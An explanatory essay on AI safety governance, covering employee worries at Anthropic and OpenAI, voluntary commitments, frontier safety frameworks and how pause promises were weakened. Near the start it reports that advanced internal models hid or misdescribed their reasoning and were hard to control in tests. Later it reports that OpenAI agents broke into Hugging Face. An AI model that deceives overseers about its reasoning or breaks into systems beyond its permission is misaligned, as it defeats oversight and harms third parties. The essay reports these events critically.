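Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would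 put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model that had allowed more time for security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this point. One of the OpenAI models involved was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so a safety criterion that applies only at release would not have covered it.

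Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources rather than a survey, so we don't know what share of employees hold these views. People who talk to reporters may well be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the account is consistent with what others had said openly. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

The report also reached people with power over the companies. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar calling for the public to "hear directly from these employees". Their testimony could provide information that outsiders can't easily get elsewhere, but employees may not feel free to give it. In 2024, 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation, according to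 South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies.

### Does the movement have access, or have the companies absorbed it?

People worried about AI safety helped found some of the leading AI developers and now hold senior jobs in them, whereas forestry campaigners did not found timber companies. On one reading, this gives the AI safety movement unusual access, because its members can raise a problem before a model exists and executives already understand the argument. Anthropic kept two restrictions on military use at great expense. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

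The other reading is that the companies absorb their critics by giving them good salaries, interesting problems and a reason to believe that leaving would make things worse. If the critics still object, the company can reorganise. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which employees speak out, and the company abolishes their team and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

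Absorption could also change the movement's demands. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. If that becomes the movement's main demand too, nobody will be pressing a developer to act before its competitors do.

Most of these examples fit either reading. OpenAI might have delayed Astra because its safety staff objected, or because a cyberattack would have badly damaged its business. A company might dissolve a safety team to silence it, or to move its members closer to the people training models.

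Decisions in which safety and profit clearly conflict would be better evidence. If employees have real access, we should sometimes see a company abandon or delay a profitable model because they objected, before an accident or a regulator forces it to, and we should see those employees keep their jobs and budgets. If the company has absorbed them, we should see it act on their warnings mainly when doing so costs little or protects its products, and they should demand less the longer they stay.

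Outsiders hear about resignations and open letters, but rarely about a model that a safety team quietly stopped. A company could help by recording each time safety staff objected to a decision, who overruled them and why, and letting an outside auditor read the record. Refusing to keep or share such a record would be modest evidence of absorption.

Employees may also be losing leverage. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase. If AI also takes over more of the research, developers will need fewer of the people who could now refuse to do it. Employees who want to limit what their company builds therefore have a reason to act soon, and to ask for something that will outlast their jobs, such as a limit in the company's frontier safety framework that outsiders can check.

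## Why did AI developers adopt safety frameworks, and why have they weakened them?

If an employee gets a limit written into a frontier safety framework, that limit may outlast their job, as long as the company doesn't change the wording. Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own between September 2023 and May 2026. The promise to stop building a model if the company can't make it safe is the most expensive one, and it has also changed the most.

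### From a White House request to state laws

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous flaws, to report what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. None of the commitments required a company to stop developing a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

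Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for any model that passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined the nearer levels in detail and left the more distant ones largely blank.

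Three months later, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which it rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024.

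Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write frameworks of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes their central promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself.

Governments then began to require what companies had volunteered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. California in September 2025 and New York that December passed laws requiring the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Illinois has added a requirement for an annual independent audit. The state laws require developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk but let them decide how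 much risk is too much.

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks. The French developer Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but still had none.

### How well did companies keep their White House promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

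Companies passed 53 percent of the tests on average. OpenAI did best with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to find and report flaws, at 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information about risks with the government, and no company could show that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

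Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was high, at 92.2 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and so passed most of these tests automatically. The other half averaged 83.9 percent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reason not to say how. But for each security test, at least one company disclosed enough to pass, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping thieves. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

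We also can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety in advanced AI, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The members include the leading developers, which had more safety work to report and might have done much of it without the commitments.

### What did the AI Safety Index find?

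The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published a broader assessment in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence available up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas.

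| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

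Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI, was the weakest area. The reviewers complained that the frameworks seldom set numerical thresholds and often left it unclear who could stop a release. At OpenAI, for example, executives can overrule the internal safety group, though a board committee can reverse their decision. The reviewers found no named decision-maker in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI.

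Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns, including the professors Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Another panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Two of the indicators strengthen this criticism, because a company can lose marks for not endorsing the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence or for not answering the institute's own survey. We can't tell how much this mattered, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The grades are best read as the opinion of well-informed people who mostly share an outlook. The Index is more useful where it describes a change in a published document, since anyone can check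 that.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Outside researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but customers can remove safeguards too, and Mistral can't recall a model once people have copied it. The objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta has one that covers the release of open weights.

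### What happened to the promise to pause?

The Index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's own documents confirm this, and OpenAI's partly confirm it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter ones if its rivals don't, but it does promise to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model it is building, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until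 its own are at least as good.

Many realistic cases fall between the two. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals are all close to building such a model, and three of the rivals have excellent safeguards. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and one rival is careless, so neither promise applies. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

Anthropic had loosened its policy in smaller ways before. In October 2024, having just finished a full round of testing three days late, it extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. That May, the month it first switched on its stricter safeguards, it excluded more kinds of rogue employee from the threats its security had to withstand. Anthropic gave a reason for each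 change, and none is alarming by itself.

The 2026 version also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and that outside experts review these reports in some circumstances. These checks make it easier to hold the company to its commitments, but those commitments are less demanding than before.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level until it has specified good enough safeguards, but the rule now covers fewer risks. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, and it moved two other risks, nuclear threats and a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided, to a list of research topics where the rule doesn't apply.

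OpenAI also added an exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception a day after OpenAI published it.

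The remaining promise faced a test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. It published this the day after reaching the conclusion, and it slowed the release. But slowing a release is a smaller step than halting development, and "cannot rule out" is vaguer than the framework's threshold. A developer that promises to stop at a threshold still has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

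The finding about Google DeepMind and Meta rests on the reviewers' reading of the companies' frameworks. The reviewers were more definite about Google DeepMind, which they thought had "effectively voided" its earlier commitments to pause.

### What reasons did Anthropic give?

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. Tests proved too crude to show whether a model had passed a threshold, the federal government had lost interest in safety rules, and a company on its own might be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at higher levels. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from intelligence agencies.

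The third reason is the most persuasive. A company that promises not to proceed without security it cannot achieve has promised to stop indefinitely, while rivals that made no such promise carry on. Anthropic argues that this could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Semafor quotes an executive's remark from Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

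The first reason, uncertainty about whether a model had passed a threshold, is weaker. Anthropic reports that when it was unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from keeping its own promise.

Critics also have a good reply to the argument about rivals. If each developer will pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without anybody slowing down. One reviewer for the Index thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In 2023, Anthropic hoped to start what it called a race to the top, in which rivals would copy its safeguards. Rivals can copy an exception just as easily, although Anthropic did not start this trend, since OpenAI adopted its exception for competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

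### Why did they adopt frameworks in the first place?

The beliefs of Anthropic's staff seem the best explanation for the first framework, which the company adopted in September 2023. At that time no law required one, no rival had one to copy, and the White House had not asked companies to name a point at which they would stop. The policy reflected the founders' worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. It was also good publicity for a company that marketed itself as more careful than its rivals, and the timing is consistent with either motive.

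Outside advocates probably mattered too, but more as experts than as protesters. When OpenAI credited others for publishing responsible scaling policies in 2023, it linked to a post by ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The effect of the public letter calling for a pause is harder to assess, because it came out in the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4, four months before the White House commitments, and either the letter or the model could have alarmed officials.

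Imitation and government pressure are almost impossible to separate in OpenAI's case. On the same page of its 2023 framework, OpenAI praises the earlier scaling policies and describes the framework as one way of meeting its White House commitments. In the 2025 version, OpenAI credits Anthropic for the format of its reports and Meta for some of its criteria, which is good evidence that developers copy details from each other. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's and only days before the Seoul summit, so the summit explains the timing better than imitation does, although Anthropic's example may explain the form.

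Expected regulation best explains the later documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a similar compliance document. The early voluntary frameworks also influenced regulation, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for these laws. The optimistic view of voluntary standards therefore fits the publication of frameworks but not pausing, which no company had yet shown to be feasible.

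### Why did they retreat?

The companies say they weakened their frameworks because of competition, and the frameworks support this explanation, since both Anthropic and OpenAI included conditions about rivals. But the companies were already competing hard in 2023, when they made the stricter promises, so competition alone doesn't explain why they later weakened them.

The models had moved closer to the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It rewrote its policy two weeks later, and says openly that it wanted to restructure it before its models reached the higher levels. A promise to pause requires almost no sacrifice while the dangerous model is years away, but a large one once it may be the next model. In the terms of research on corporate campaigns, the concession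 cost rose sharply, while nobody had done much to make breaking the promise more damaging to the company.

New state laws may have contributed to the weakening. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This gives them a legal reason to promise less. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their compliance documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary ones. Neither company cites legal risk as a reason for weakening its promises, so this explanation is only a guess based on the timing.

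Government indifference is a more likely explanation for Anthropic's new policy than government threats. Anthropic had expected officials to see the dangers and help by the time it reached the higher levels, and by early 2026 it had concluded that this wasn't happening. The new policy happened to take effect on 24 February, the same day that Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive an ultimatum about military use of Claude. But a company doesn't rewrite a policy of this length in a day, and the Pentagon's demands concerned restrictions on its use of Claude, which Anthropic left in place.

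The government soon became more involved. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its new model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI's next model faced similar restrictions. Anthropic had given up its promise to stop on its own, but the government could still stop it, though only after release and for the government's own reasons.

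Outside criticism has not reversed the retreat. After readers questioned the wording of Anthropic's new policy, the company clarified two points within six weeks, and later that month it gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews, but it did not restore the promise to pause. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the Index was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now answer its survey. xAI, however, failed to answer for the first time since the first edition.

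### Can the industry write its own standard?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Political scientists call this kind of sudden, visible harm a focusing event, because it makes it harder for officials to delay acting on a familiar warning. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the case succeeds, it will increase the legal risk of weak safeguards for every developer. It could also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, because describing a danger in detail helps prove that they foresaw it.

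Developers had already begun to argue for common standards. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that ideally third parties would govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Until then, it suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this through voluntary schemes. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place to start, since it already publishes technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice.

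Anthropic will match its rivals' safeguards only if it has strong evidence of what they are. Separate frameworks can't provide that evidence, but a shared standard could if a trusted auditor visited every developer. The risk is that the industry writes a standard weak enough for its least willing member to accept, as the chemical companies did with Responsible Care. An American body would also have no power over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

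The developers' proposals for a joint slowdown are more ambitious but vaguer. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow down or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals depend on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. No company has offered to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

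On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord followed the break-in by about two months, which suggests that the break-in helped bring it about. The break-in can't have been the only cause, because the Commerce Department had already intervened in June. By then the companies also had their own reasons to want common rules, including the growing number of state laws.

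Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised for having no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The accord clearly improves on those commitments by including auditors and dates. The auditors' effect will depend on what they check and whether anyone outside the company sees the results. Companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check a developer against except its own framework.
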